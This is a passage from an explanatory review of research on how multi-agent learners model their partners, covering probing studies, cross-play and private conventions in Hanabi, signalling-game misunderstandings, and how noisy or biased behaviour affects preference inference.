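| Landmark 1 | 65% | 28% | 5% |
| Landmark 2 | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| Landmark 3 | 3% | 2% | 78% |

When agent 3 played with its usual partners, the team succeeded in 48% of episodes. With the fixed partners, agent 3 did much better when landmark 3, its favourite, was free, and almost always failed when it was taken. Its policy fitted the habits of the two agents it had trained with. Testing it only with those two agents would not have revealed this, because they normally left landmark 3 free. Cross-play can expose the same weakness.

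The probe scores of 50–70% came from different agents than the ones that failed this test, so the study does not show that an agent can represent its partners' destinations and then ignore them. The shuffled agents succeeded about as often with the fixed partners as with each other. Other changes to training helped less. When all three agents used the same network, they did worse together than the standard agents did, but better with the fixed partners. Training several alternative policies for each agent improved results among trained agents but did not close the gap between those results and the results with fixed partners.

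### Partners who work at different speeds

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents represent a partner's abilities, which are more lasting than the destination a partner chooses in each episode. The agents play Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible. One job is to put ingredients in the pot, and the other is to serve the finished soup.

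The partner follows a fixed policy but has to wait a set number of time steps between actions. The wait can differ for each job, so a partner might be quick at preparing and slow at serving. The learner cannot see these waiting times, but it can decide at any moment which job the partner works on. The researchers drew the partner's two waiting times from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps in training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 steps in testing.

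The learner is a recurrent network, which carries a list of 128 numbers from one time step to the next. At each step it combines this memory with what it observes, so it can gather evidence about a partner over an episode. It was rewarded for delivering soups and, early in training, also for putting onions in the pot and starting to cook. It was not trained to predict the partner. The learner's own waiting time was fixed at 2 steps. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that with a shorter wait, the learner settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner's abilities, and with a longer wait, it had trouble learning an effective policy at all.

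They compared this learner with three baselines:

- a network without memory, which tests whether the learner needs to gather evidence over time
- a recurrent network trained with a single partner, which tests whether variety in training matters
- a recurrent network trained with varied partners but unable to choose their jobs, which tests whether control matters

The main learner earned more than the first two baselines across five kitchen layouts. It also matched partners to jobs better, with partners spending more of their time on the job they did faster. The test partners were new, although waiting times of 2 and 3 steps had also occurred in training.

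The researchers then probed the memories of the three recurrent networks. For each time *t*, they averaged a network's memory from the start of the episode up to *t* and trained a linear probe on that average to predict the partner's waiting time at one of the jobs. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than one trained on random numbers. Scores then rose for all three networks, and were highest for the main learner and clearly lowest for the network that could not choose its partners' jobs.

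This analysis is weaker evidence about new partners than the reward comparison. It used 46 partners, but the five test values make only 25 pairs, so some partners must have had other waiting times. The researchers also trained each probe on 16 of the 20 episodes with each partner and tested it on the other four, so every partner in the test data was also in the training data. Holding some partners out of the probe's training data would show whether it could predict the speed of an unfamiliar partner.

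### Why control over the partner matters

Information about a partner is worth storing only if it can change what the learner does. If *z* stands for the partner's abilities, *a* for the learner's choice and R for the resulting reward, the value of knowing *z* is

E[maxₐ R(a, z)] − maxₐ E[R(a, z)],

where E averages over the partners that the learner may meet. The first term is the average reward when the learner can choose differently for each partner, and the second is the best it can do with one choice for all of them.

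Suppose that half of all partners are quick at preparing and the other half at serving. A team delivers 10 soups if the partner does the job it is quick at, and 4 if it does the other. A learner that assigns the jobs and knows which kind of partner it has will always deliver 10. Without that knowledge it will average 7 whichever job it assigns, so knowing adds 3 soups. If the learner cannot assign jobs and would cook the same way with either partner, knowing adds nothing, and reward does nothing to preserve that knowledge during training. Mon-Williams and colleagues favour this explanation, which fits their observation that a faster learner stopped taking account of its partner.

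The benefit of telling partners apart does not explain all of the results. A network trained with one partner has nothing to gain from telling partners apart, yet probes read partners' speeds more accurately from its memory than from the memory of the network without control. A recurrent memory keeps traces of past events, and a slow partner produces a different sequence of events from a fast one, perhaps including more time with an empty pot. A probe can find these traces even if training never made them useful.

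The networks also had different opportunities to observe their partners. A learner that assigns jobs can try a partner at both. The network without control saw its partner do the second job only after the researchers switched jobs halfway through, which may partly explain its low score. Feeding the same recorded episodes to all three networks would remove this difference, and adding an untrained recurrent network would show how much a probe can read from traces of the episode alone. The probe trained on random numbers cannot show this, because those numbers contain no trace of the episode.

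### Adapting to a new partner and working without sight

In a second experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner during the episode. In training, they did this in half of the episodes, at a random moment in the middle part. In testing, they always did it at step 300 of 600, and the new partner had the opposite strengths. Soup production dropped and then recovered in all three kitchens tested. The learner had assigned the first partner mostly to preparing, and it assigned the second mostly to serving. Its memory also shifted from states typical of episodes with the first kind of partner to states typical of the second.

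This is better evidence than a probe score that the learner uses information about its partner, because its decisions changed with the partner's abilities. However, a cruder policy that simply tried the other assignment whenever soups came slowly could recover in the same way without storing anything about speeds. Pairing the learner with a partner that is slow at both jobs could distinguish these explanations. The crude policy would keep switching, while a learner with a model of the partner should settle on the better of the two poor assignments.

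In a third experiment, a "blind" learner received only its own position, the direction it faced and what it held, so it never saw its partner. The partner prepared ingredients but acted randomly on some share of its steps. The researchers tested the learner with partners at six new levels of reliability, with competent partners acting randomly on 0 to 10% of steps and incompetent ones on 90 to 100%. A blind recurrent learner trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for a network without memory.

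Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind learner also models its partners, but their evidence is its soup deliveries, and they report no probe results for it. Training with unreliable partners could instead teach a cautious routine that works with anyone, such as adding onions whenever the soup is not ready. A more direct test would compare how much of the preparation the learner does itself with good and bad partners. For each kitchen, the researchers also trained five networks and kept the one that earned the most reward, so the main experiments show that partner models can arise from reward but not how often they do.

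### Probing across training

The probe curves of Matiisen and colleagues and of Mon-Williams and colleagues run over time steps within an episode, not over training. They show how a trained network's representation of its partner changes as it receives more evidence. To find out when the network learned to represent its partner, researchers have to probe successive training checkpoints.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of the method, although its agent has no partner. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The researchers probed the agent's activations for its future behaviour. For every square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push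 a box off that square and in which direction.

The researchers saved a checkpoint after every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million training steps. At each checkpoint, they ran the agent to collect new activations and trained new probes. A probe from an earlier checkpoint could fail simply because the network had come to store the same information in a different form. The correct answers for the probes also change, because they depend on the agent's behaviour, which changes as it learns. In a study of partners, these answers would also change if the partner were learning.

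As with favourite landmarks, a probe can be right most of the time by always giving the most common answer. Here that answer is usually "never", because in many puzzles the agent never returns to most squares. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for all the answers. The F1 score for one answer is 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), where *p* is the share of the probe's uses of that answer that are correct, and *r* is the share of the answer's true occurrences that the probe finds. If "never" is right for 90% of squares, a probe that always gives it is 90% accurate, but its macro F1 score is only 0.19, because its F1 score is 0.95 for "never" and 0 for each of the four directions.

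Probe scores rose quickly at the start of training and improved slightly after the first 50 million steps. At each checkpoint, the researchers forced the agent to wait five steps before moving and counted how many more puzzles it then solved. This benefit rose with the probe scores. Many abilities improve over the same period, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that the representations caused the benefit.

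### Checkpoints from team games

Two studies of large team games have probed agents at several points in training. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents over about 450,000 games of Capture the Flag, in which two teams of two try to carry each other's flags home on a new map each game. Theyposed 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, each at five moments in the past, present and future, and trained a linear probe for each of the 200 resulting features. They also trained these probes on an untrained network of the same design.

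The agent represented its own base first, then the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Later it came to represent its teammate's situation and tagging opponents, which sends them back to their base. After 45,000 games, information about whether the teammate was holding the flag was spread across many units. By about 200,000 games, a single unit was active only when the teammate had the flag. A model of a partner can therefore change form during training after the information is already present, so looking only for single units would have dated the information's first appearance much too late.

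These features are closer to facts about the game than to a partner's goals or beliefs. Players can see the status of the flags on the screen, so the unit could partly be responding to that display. The training also encouraged agents to track their teammates more than "reward alone" suggests. The agents' starting rewards included points when a teammate picked up, captured or returned a flag, and an additional training loss made the network predict upcoming rewards, so information about the teammate was useful for both earning and predicting reward.

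By contrast, the agents followed teammates very often midway through training but then mostly stopped, and they defended their home base more towards the end. How often an agent shows an apparently social behaviour is a poor guide to what it represents, because an agent may stop following its teammate after finding a better strategy and still keep track of where the teammate is.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, studied a system that plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They trained decoders to predict from the system's memory how soon an event would happen. The target value is 1 just before the event and is multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each earlier frame, so it is about 0.37 at 900 frames before. Predictions of the team's own objectives, such as destroying a tower, had peaked by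 version 10,000 of the system, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000.

The order is plausible, since the system controls its own team's plans but has to infer the enemy's. It is uncertain how much of the later improvement comes from a better model of the opponent. The system trained against current and past versions of itself, so its opponents also changed, and their attacks may have become easier to predict. Some events can also be predicted from the visible state of the game, since a badly damaged tower is likely to fall soon whatever the enemy intends. Raiman and colleagues report no observation baseline that would show how much a decoder could predict this way. Their decoders were also small neural networks instead of linear probes, so the decoders could do more of the inference themselves.

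Neither study followed a representation of a partner's goals or abilities over training while keeping the partners the same. Someone could do this by saving checkpoints of the Overcooked learner, replaying the same recorded episodes through each one, and training new probes for each checkpoint. Because the partners and the evidence about them would stay the same, any rise in probe scores would have to come from changes in the learner. Repeating this over several training runs would also be important. Kobayashi and colleagues did so by averaging over ten networks for each checkpoint.

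### Testing whether the agent uses the information

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present, so Bush and colleagues tested whether their agent used it. A linear probe has a list of weights for each answer. Adding that list to the agent's activations at a square makes them more like the activations that go with that answer. They built puzzles with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They then added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of similar size.

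| Layer | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Changes made with the probe weights worked far better than changes made with random weights, which is strong evidence that the agent uses these representations. The comparison was needed because random changes alone sent the agent along the long route in roughly 30% of cases at most layers.

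A similar test on the Overcooked learner would add the weights for "slow at serving" to its memory and check whether the learner then moved the partner to preparing. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a related experiment for future work, in which the learner starts an episode with the memory from an earlier one. If that memory holds a usable model of the partner, it should help the learner with the same partner and cause mistakes at first with a partner that has the opposite strengths.

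The result could still be ambiguous, because the learner's memory may contain its own decision as well as the partner's speed. A record of having sent the partner to prepare would predict that the partner is quicker at preparing, and changing that record would also change the assignment. Comparing partners that differ in speed but need the same assignment would help separate the two. For example, partners with waiting times of 1 and 3 steps should get the same job as those with 8 and 10. If a probe can distinguish these two kinds of partner, it is detecting more than the decision.

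In an interaction, one changed action alters the history on which all later decisions depend, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language models, points out. The study therefore removes the relevant direction from the activations and has the agents replay the whole interaction. If **u** is a unit vector in that direction, the removal replaces the activations **h** with **h** − (**h**·**u**)**u**. In the kitchen, a learner that lost its estimate of the partner's speed might assign the wrong job and then correct itself, or it might never recover, and its next action alone would not show which.

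*The SocialAI School* (2023) tests what an agent has learned about its partner by training it in one role of a shared task, then measuring how quickly it learns the partner's role. Knowing the environment would give the agent a head start, so the paper compares it with an agent that first learned a version of the task without a partner. Any remaining advantage should come from what the first agent learned about its partner's side of the task.

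In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) in effect asked whether agents trained only on task reward fail to learn useful models of other agents. In their game, the agents do not know at first which of two landmarks is the target. Team members get a clue, a weighted sum of their distances to the target, while an adversary has to infer the target from their movements. The researchers trained the agents' networks to explicitly represent beliefs about the target, and in some versions added a reward for predicting what other agents believed. The team's average score was 1.89 with task reward alone, 2.21 when its members represented their own beliefs, and 2.76 with the added prediction reward. The adversary also did better when it received the added reward.

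This suggests that task reward alone had not produced all the belief modelling that would have helped. The results are preliminary because they come from five training runs in one simple game. Oguntola and colleagues also report game scores but not the accuracy of the belief predictions. The added reward also encourages agents to reach situations where others' beliefs are easy to predict, so some of the gain may come from different behaviour rather than a better understanding of the other agents.

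## Coordination without shared understanding

Two agents can earn the full reward every time they interact and still disagree about what each signal means. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens in a signalling game, a kind of coordination problem introduced by the philosopher David Lewis.

### A game with only a signal and a reward in common

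In each episode, one agent is the sender and another the receiver, and every agent plays both roles over time. The sender sees the state of the environment, such as a red or green light, and sends a signal. The receiver gets the signal but cannot see the state, and it chooses an action, such as opening or closing a switch. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the action is right for the state and −1 if it is wrong. The sender never sees the action, and neither agent knows in advance which action suits which state. The researchers use this as an extreme model of partners with very different senses, such as a person and a machine.

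Each agent keeps two records for every signal. One holds the total reward it received after sending the signal in each state, and the other holds the total reward it received after each action it took in response to the signal. The agent favours the choices with the highest totals. The records are separate, so an agent can use a signal one way as a sender and another way as a receiver.

Besides average reward, Kondylidis and colleagues measure how often the sender's *intent is met*, meaning that the receiver takes the action the sender would have taken on receiving the same signal. A *successful misunderstanding* is an episode that earns a positive reward even though the intent was not met. The term "intent" is loose, because the sender has no plan for the receiver and the measure only compares how the two agents respond to the same signal.

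Suppose that action 1 is right in state 1 and action 2 is right in state 2. Agents X and Y have settled on these habits:

| Agent | Sends in state 1 | Sends in state 2 | Action on receiving c | Action on receiving d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | c | d | 2 | 1 |
| Y | d | c | 1 | 2 |

When X sees state 1, it sends c and Y correctly takes action 1. X would have taken action 2 in response to c, so its intent was not met. When Y sees state 2, it also sends c, and X correctly takes action 2, although Y would have taken action 1. The same thing happens with d in the other two cases. The pair earns the full reward in all four possible episodes, but the sender's intent is never met, so every episode is a successful misunderstanding.

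If X assumed that Y responded to signals as X does, it would conclude from its rewards that action 2 is right in state 1 and action 1 is right in state 2, when the reverse is true. Any learner that starts by simulating others as if they were like itself, as Cuzzolin recommends, risks the same kind of mistake.

Some standard measures of communication would not detect the problem. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where messages are related to what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. X and Y would pass tests for both.

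### Why a third agent breaks the arrangement

Suppose a third agent, Z, talks to both X and Y. When X sends c, the state is 1 and Z should take action 1. When Y sends c, the state is 2 and Z should take action 2. Z responds only to the signal and not to who sent it, so it will take the wrong action with one of them.

For all three pairs to succeed, Y and Z must respond alike to X's signals, and X and Z must respond alike to Y's. If everyone uses the same two signals, all three agents must therefore interpret them the same way. This argument assumes that Z responds the same way to a signal whoever sends it. If every agent kept separate records for each partner, the misunderstanding between X and Y could persist indefinitely.

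Kondylidis and colleagues tested this in experiments with two phases of 10,000 episodes each. The agents developed their signals in the first phase and met new partners in the second. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times.

| First phase | Change in second phase | Reward, end of first phase | Intent met, end of first phase | Reward, end of second phase | Intent met, end of second phase |
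|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | A third joins | 1.00 | 49% | 0.80 | 70% |
| Three agents, all pairs interact | A fourth joins | 0.99 | 98% | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three agents, two of them kept apart | All pairs interact | 0.99 | 50% | 0.71 | 69% |

Because a wrong action loses a point, a reward of 0.80 means the agents were right in 90% of episodes, and 0.71 means about 86%.

In about 40% of the two-agent runs the intent was nearly always met, and in another 40% it almost never was, so the 49% figure does not mean that each pair half understood each other. Each agent's signals only have to suit the other's responses, so signalling from X to Y can settle independently of signalling from Y to X.

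The learning curves do not show this. With two agents, reward rose from 0.60 in the first 100 episodes to 1.00 at the end of the phase, while the share of intents met stayed at 49%. Three agents that all interacted learned more slowly at first, with a reward of 0.36 after 100 episodes, so the two-agent system looked better on early reward alone. But the three agents' share of intents met rose from 56% to 98%.

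The condition with restricted partners shows that a hidden misunderstanding can make a new pair fail every time. In the first phase, agents A and B each interact only with C. Both adapt to C, so they acquire the same habits. These may be the habits of X, which sends c in state 1 and takes action 2 on receiving c, and two agents like X always fail together. If A and B become like X in half of the runs, and they make up one of three equally common pairs, the average reward should be 1/3 in those runs and 1 in the rest, or 0.67 overall. The actual average was 0.69 just after the restriction ended and rose only to 0.71 after another 10,000 episodes.

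The learning rule probably explains some of this failure to recover. The agents stopped trying random actions after episode 5,000, and old rewards counted as much as new ones in their totals. Familiar partners also kept rewarding each other's habits. Agents that kept exploring, or gave more weight to recent results, might have repaired the misunderstanding.

Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that agents develop shared meanings only if there are at least three of them and each can interact with every other. They got the same result in a game with three states and three actions, and in one with unequal rewards. Even four agents developed misunderstandings when they were split into two groups and interacted only across the groups. Two agents that need a shared code could train with a third, which can then leave.

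*Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019) had reported the same threshold with neural networks. Two agents each saw half of an image, exchanged messages, and then both had to pick the right caption from ten. Pairs that trained together did well, but an agent from such a pair scored 10% when matched with a copy of itself, no better than guessing. Agents trained in groups of three or more did as well with copies of themselves as with others. Pairing an agent with its own copy is therefore a simple test for this kind of misunderstanding, and X would fail this test in every episode.

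### Cross-play and private conventions

Cross-play applies the same idea to agents from separate training runs. When two-player teams A and B exchange members, their score is

XP(A, B) = ½[J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)],

where J is the average total reward and A₁ is the first player of team A. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, compare the average of this score with the average for intact teams, known as the self-play score. A large gap shows that agents depend on *private conventions*, arbitrary arrangements that work only among agents that trained together. The agent of Matiisen and colleagues that could not give up its favourite landmark had the same weakness.

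*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must avoid collisions. One team learns to swerve left and another to swerve right, and robots from different training runs crash half the time. Unlike X and Y, the robots in each team agree about what to do. A low cross-play score therefore does not prove that partners misunderstood each other in training. In the signalling game, two pairs could each have their intent met in every episode and fail when they swap partners, because c stands for state 1 in one pair and state 2 in the other.

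The best-known case is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and try to play cards in the right order for a maximum of 25 points. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading method of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 with each other. In one pair that had not trained together, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

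Their remedy, Other-Play, stops agents from relying on interchangeable labels. It shuffles the colour names separately for each player in every training game, so a code such as "the fifth colour means discard" no longer works. The researchers illustrate the principle with a game in which two strangers get a reward only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine, but strangers who do this match only one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

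In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable. Scores with training partners stayed at about 24, so they did not reflect the improvement. Twenty members of a board game club then played with two bots, averaging 15.75 points with an Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a standard one. The standard bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so that score was a poor predictor of how it would do with people.

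Other-Play does not remove every private convention. One of its agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works when the colours are shuffled. Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play can have several equally good but incompatible solutions, so separate runs may still produce different ones.

Agents may share an interpretation that people would not recognise. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found that agents playing a game about images developed internal representations that matched each other almost perfectly but did not capture what kinds of object the images showed.

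### Recent results with unfamiliar partners

Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can still score far worse in cross-play, where they are paired with agents from other training runs, than with their training partners. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) report five-player Hanabi teams that scored 24.09 with their training partners and 0.32 in cross-play. A larger training bonus for varied actions, which discourages early commitment to an arbitrary convention, raised the cross-play score to 21.27 and lowered the score with training partners only to 23.32. In the two-player game, the larger bonus almost closed the gap.

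These tests pair agents that the same researchers trained with the same code, which could make the tests too easy. To check this, Wolski and colleagues trained Other-Play agents to play Yokai, a cooperative card game, using 11 variants of the code. The cross-play score was 4.89 when partners were trained with the same variant and 4.85 when they were trained with different variants. Differences in code therefore had little effect, but all the agents still used the same learning method.

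*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested Hanabi agents with much less familiar partners. One group of partners, from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), had learned from records of human games. Another partner was a program that follows the H-group conventions, a published set of rules that many human players use to interpret hints. Chirra and colleagues also had language models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 write and test programs that, once finished, play the game without further help from the model.

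| Two-player Hanabi agent | Training partner or own copy | Separate run of same method | Bots trained on human games | H-group program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Reinforcement learning, larger bonus for varied actions | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Fable 5.1's programs, no conventions given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable 5.1's programs, H-group conventions given | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

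The second row shows that agents can be almost perfectly compatible with agents from separate runs of the same method and still fail with an unfamiliar partner. The low scores slightly exaggerate the failure, because Chirra and colleagues score a game as zero if the players make too many mistakes, regardless of how many points they had already earned.

The last two rows show that a poor score with a stranger need not mean poor understanding, since a strategy that is sensible with some partners can fail with others. When Fable 5.1 received a written description of the H-group conventions, its programs' score with the H-group program rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the H-group program gets with a copy of itself. Much of the earlier shortfall therefore came from not knowing a convention that the partner had good reason to follow. The same description slightly lowered the score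 with the bots trained on human games.

A partner that an agent has not trained with can also lead it into unfamiliar situations. *OvercookedV2* (2025) attributes one cross-play gap in the kitchen game to there being two equally good strategies, since partners who had learned different ones ended up in positions they had not seen in training. Training on a wider range of positions greatly reduced such failures.

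An agent can also succeed in cross-play without a partner model. One that always pulls the 0.9 lever does well with any partner that reasons the same way, but it stores nothing about that partner. Separate runs of one language model may arrive at the same conventions because they share everything the model learned before it wrote the programs.

Tasks where the partners have to work out a convention during the episode are more informative. Chirra and colleagues used two such kitchens from the newer version of Overcooked. Standard reinforcement learning agents scored 145 and 194 with their training partners but −81 and −30 in cross-play. Fable 5.1's programs scored 172 and 218 in cross-play. The researchers could also read the programs' code to see how they work. Some track the partner's behaviour, signal which convention they will use, and switch to a new one when the partner departs from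 it.

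## How noise in behaviour changes learning

A program that adopts a new convention whenever its partner departs from the old one can mistake a slip for a change of convention. Any learner that models others has this problem, because behaviour doesn't perfectly reflect what someone wants. Noise can slow learning or lead to a wrong answer, but it can also provide information that perfectly regular behaviour would not.

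### Slips, misreadings and close choices

Suppose the record shows Mira on the third floor one morning. She may have pressed the wrong lift button, which is execution noise. She may have gone to the second floor as usual while a faulty sensor recorded the third. Or she may like the tea on the third floor almost as much as her usual coffee, and choose between them more or less at random.

A slip has real consequences. Mira is now on the wrong floor, and going straight back to the lift would be evidence that she did not mean to be there. A sensor error changes only the learner's record. A close choice is not an error, and how often she picks tea indicates how much she likes it. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, separate slips from misreadings in games. A slip counts as the player's move and determines both players' scores, whereas a misreading leaves the scores unchanged.

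### How many more observations slips require

In the simplest case, a target intends the same action every time, either left or right, and a slip reverses each action with probability ε. If each observed left counts as +1 and each right as −1, the average score for a target that intends left is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. Slips shrink the signal from 1 to 1 − 2ε. Random variation in an average of *n* observations falls as 1/√*n*, so the number of observations needed to identify the intended action grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². At ε = 0.5 the signal is zero, and no number of observations is enough to identify the intended action.

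By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, a learner that goes with the majority of *n* observations is wrong with probability at most exp(−*n*(1 − 2ε)²/2), where ε is the rate at which the target slips. Keeping this bound below 1% takes 12 observations when the target slips 5% of the time and 37 when it slips 25% of the time.

The simple formula's guarantee requires more observations than necessary, especially when noise is low. By exact calculation, three observations are enough at 5% noise and 19 are enough at 25%, about a sixfold increase.

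### Slower learning and wrong answers

A target may also vary what it intends. If it intends left a share *p* of the time, the share of lefts that the learner observes is

*q* = ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

A learner that knows ε can calculate *p* from *q*, since *p* = (*q* − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies the sampling error in *q*, so the learner needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many observations to estimate *p* as precisely as *q*. It learns more slowly but still reaches the right answer.

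A learner that ignores slips mistakes *q*, how often the target goes left, for *p*, how often it intends to. If the target always intends left but slips 10% of the time, this learner concludes that it intends left 90% of the time, and more data will not correct the error. A learner that assumes a slip rate of 5% gets a little closer, at about 94%.

Both learners still give the correct probability for the target's next action, so their mistakes matter only when the slip rate changes. If the building installs larger lift buttons and Mira stops pressing the wrong one, a learner that has separated her intentions from her slips can raise its forecast to 100% at once.

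### What irregular choices reveal

Perfectly consistent choices can hide how much someone prefers one thing to another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action worth 0 points and a gamble with an equal chance of winning some points or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if a win is worth 11 points but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a person who compares the outcomes and never errs will prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, so a learner can infer the order of the outcomes from these answers but not whether to gamble.

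Boltzmann choice, which makes a person less consistent when options are close in value, supplies the missing information. With β = 0.1, the person prefers the safe result to the loss 73% of the time. They prefer the win to the safe result 75% of the time if the win is worth 11, and 71% if it is worth 9. The learner can tell which gap is larger by comparing the two frequencies, even without knowing β. But it would need to see about 4,000 choices of each kind for the difference between 73% and 75% to reach two standard errors.

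Knox and colleagues prove that consistent preferences are enough to recover the best behaviour, even without noise, if people judge decisions instead of outcomes. Such people would approve of a sensible gamble even when it loses.

*Human irrationality* tests whether systematic biases can be informative too. Its simulated people planned in eight biased or noisy ways, such as optimistically, only a few steps ahead or by the Boltzmann rule. They acted in 20 small random tasks with 64 possible reward functions, and an observer that knew each person's bias updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For every type except a distorted perception of gains and losses, at least one strength of the bias let the observer infer the reward better than it could from a fully rational person. Optimism helped most when the observer saw 30 steps of behaviour. Extreme settings often made inference worse, since a person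 who acts completely at random reveals nothing about the reward.

The paper explains this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing someone's policy reduces uncertainty about their reward. If people with different rewards all behave the same way, the mutual information is zero. In a driving simulation, a driver with one of four possible reward functions had to merge into traffic. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it behaved much the same under all four, and the observer's average loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 for guessing. When it planned only three steps ahead, it went off the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. The loss fell to 0.690, which means the observer typically gave the correct reward function a probability of 50%.

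An observer that assumed the wrong kind of irrationality, treating every biased person as a Boltzmann chooser, sometimes ended up with worse beliefs than it had before it saw any behaviour. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward because the larger one is too far away for them to plan for. The Boltzmann observer infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. Seeing the person do this again would make the observer more confident in that inference, so this kind of misspecification can make beliefs worse as data accumulate.

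The observer often did better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength than when it assumed Boltzmann choice. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness was better than assuming Boltzmann choice. However, an observer needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. These gains are also best cases, because each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several that nobody has fully described.

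### Why uncertain decisions are informative

A target that never chooses at random can still reveal how strong its preferences are if it has to act on incomplete evidence. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor who decides whether to treat emergency patients for a heart attack. Let *c* be the loss from treating a patient who is not having a heart attack, and 1 − *c* the loss from failing to treat a patient who is. The doctor minimises expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. At *c* = 0.2, a missed heart attack is four times as bad as a needless treatment, so the doctor treats anyone with a probability of 20% or more.

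If the tests always gave a certain answer, every doctor would treat the patients with heart attacks and nobody else, whatever their value of *c*, so a learner could not tell from their decisions how they weigh the two mistakes. When the evidence is uncertain, the learner can look for *c*, the probability of a heart attack at which a doctor starts to treat.

To find *c* to within a distance *w*, the learner needs to see at least one patient just above the threshold and one just below it. Suppose that a share of at least *dw* of all patients falls within *w* of the threshold on each side, where *d* measures how common such borderline cases are. The probability that *n* patients include none on a given side is at most exp(−*ndw*). Allowing for both sides, the learner succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

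*n* ≥ ln(2/δ)/(*dw*).

If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then *d* = 1, and finding *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 74 decisions. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

Their result also covers some doctors who decide badly. A doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate still has a threshold, applied to the probability implied by those two measurements. If the learner knows which measurements the doctor uses, the same number of decisions is enough. If it doesn't, the result requires a further technical condition, and the number of decisions grows with 1/*w*² instead of 1/*w*. This result is more hopeful than Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result because it restricts how the doctor can be irrational.

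However, the method looks for a threshold that agrees with every decision, so one absent-minded mistake could mean that no such threshold exists. The learner must also know how likely each patient was to be having a heart attack given the evidence, and Laidlaw and Russell concede that it rarely does in practice.

### When players respond to each other's slips

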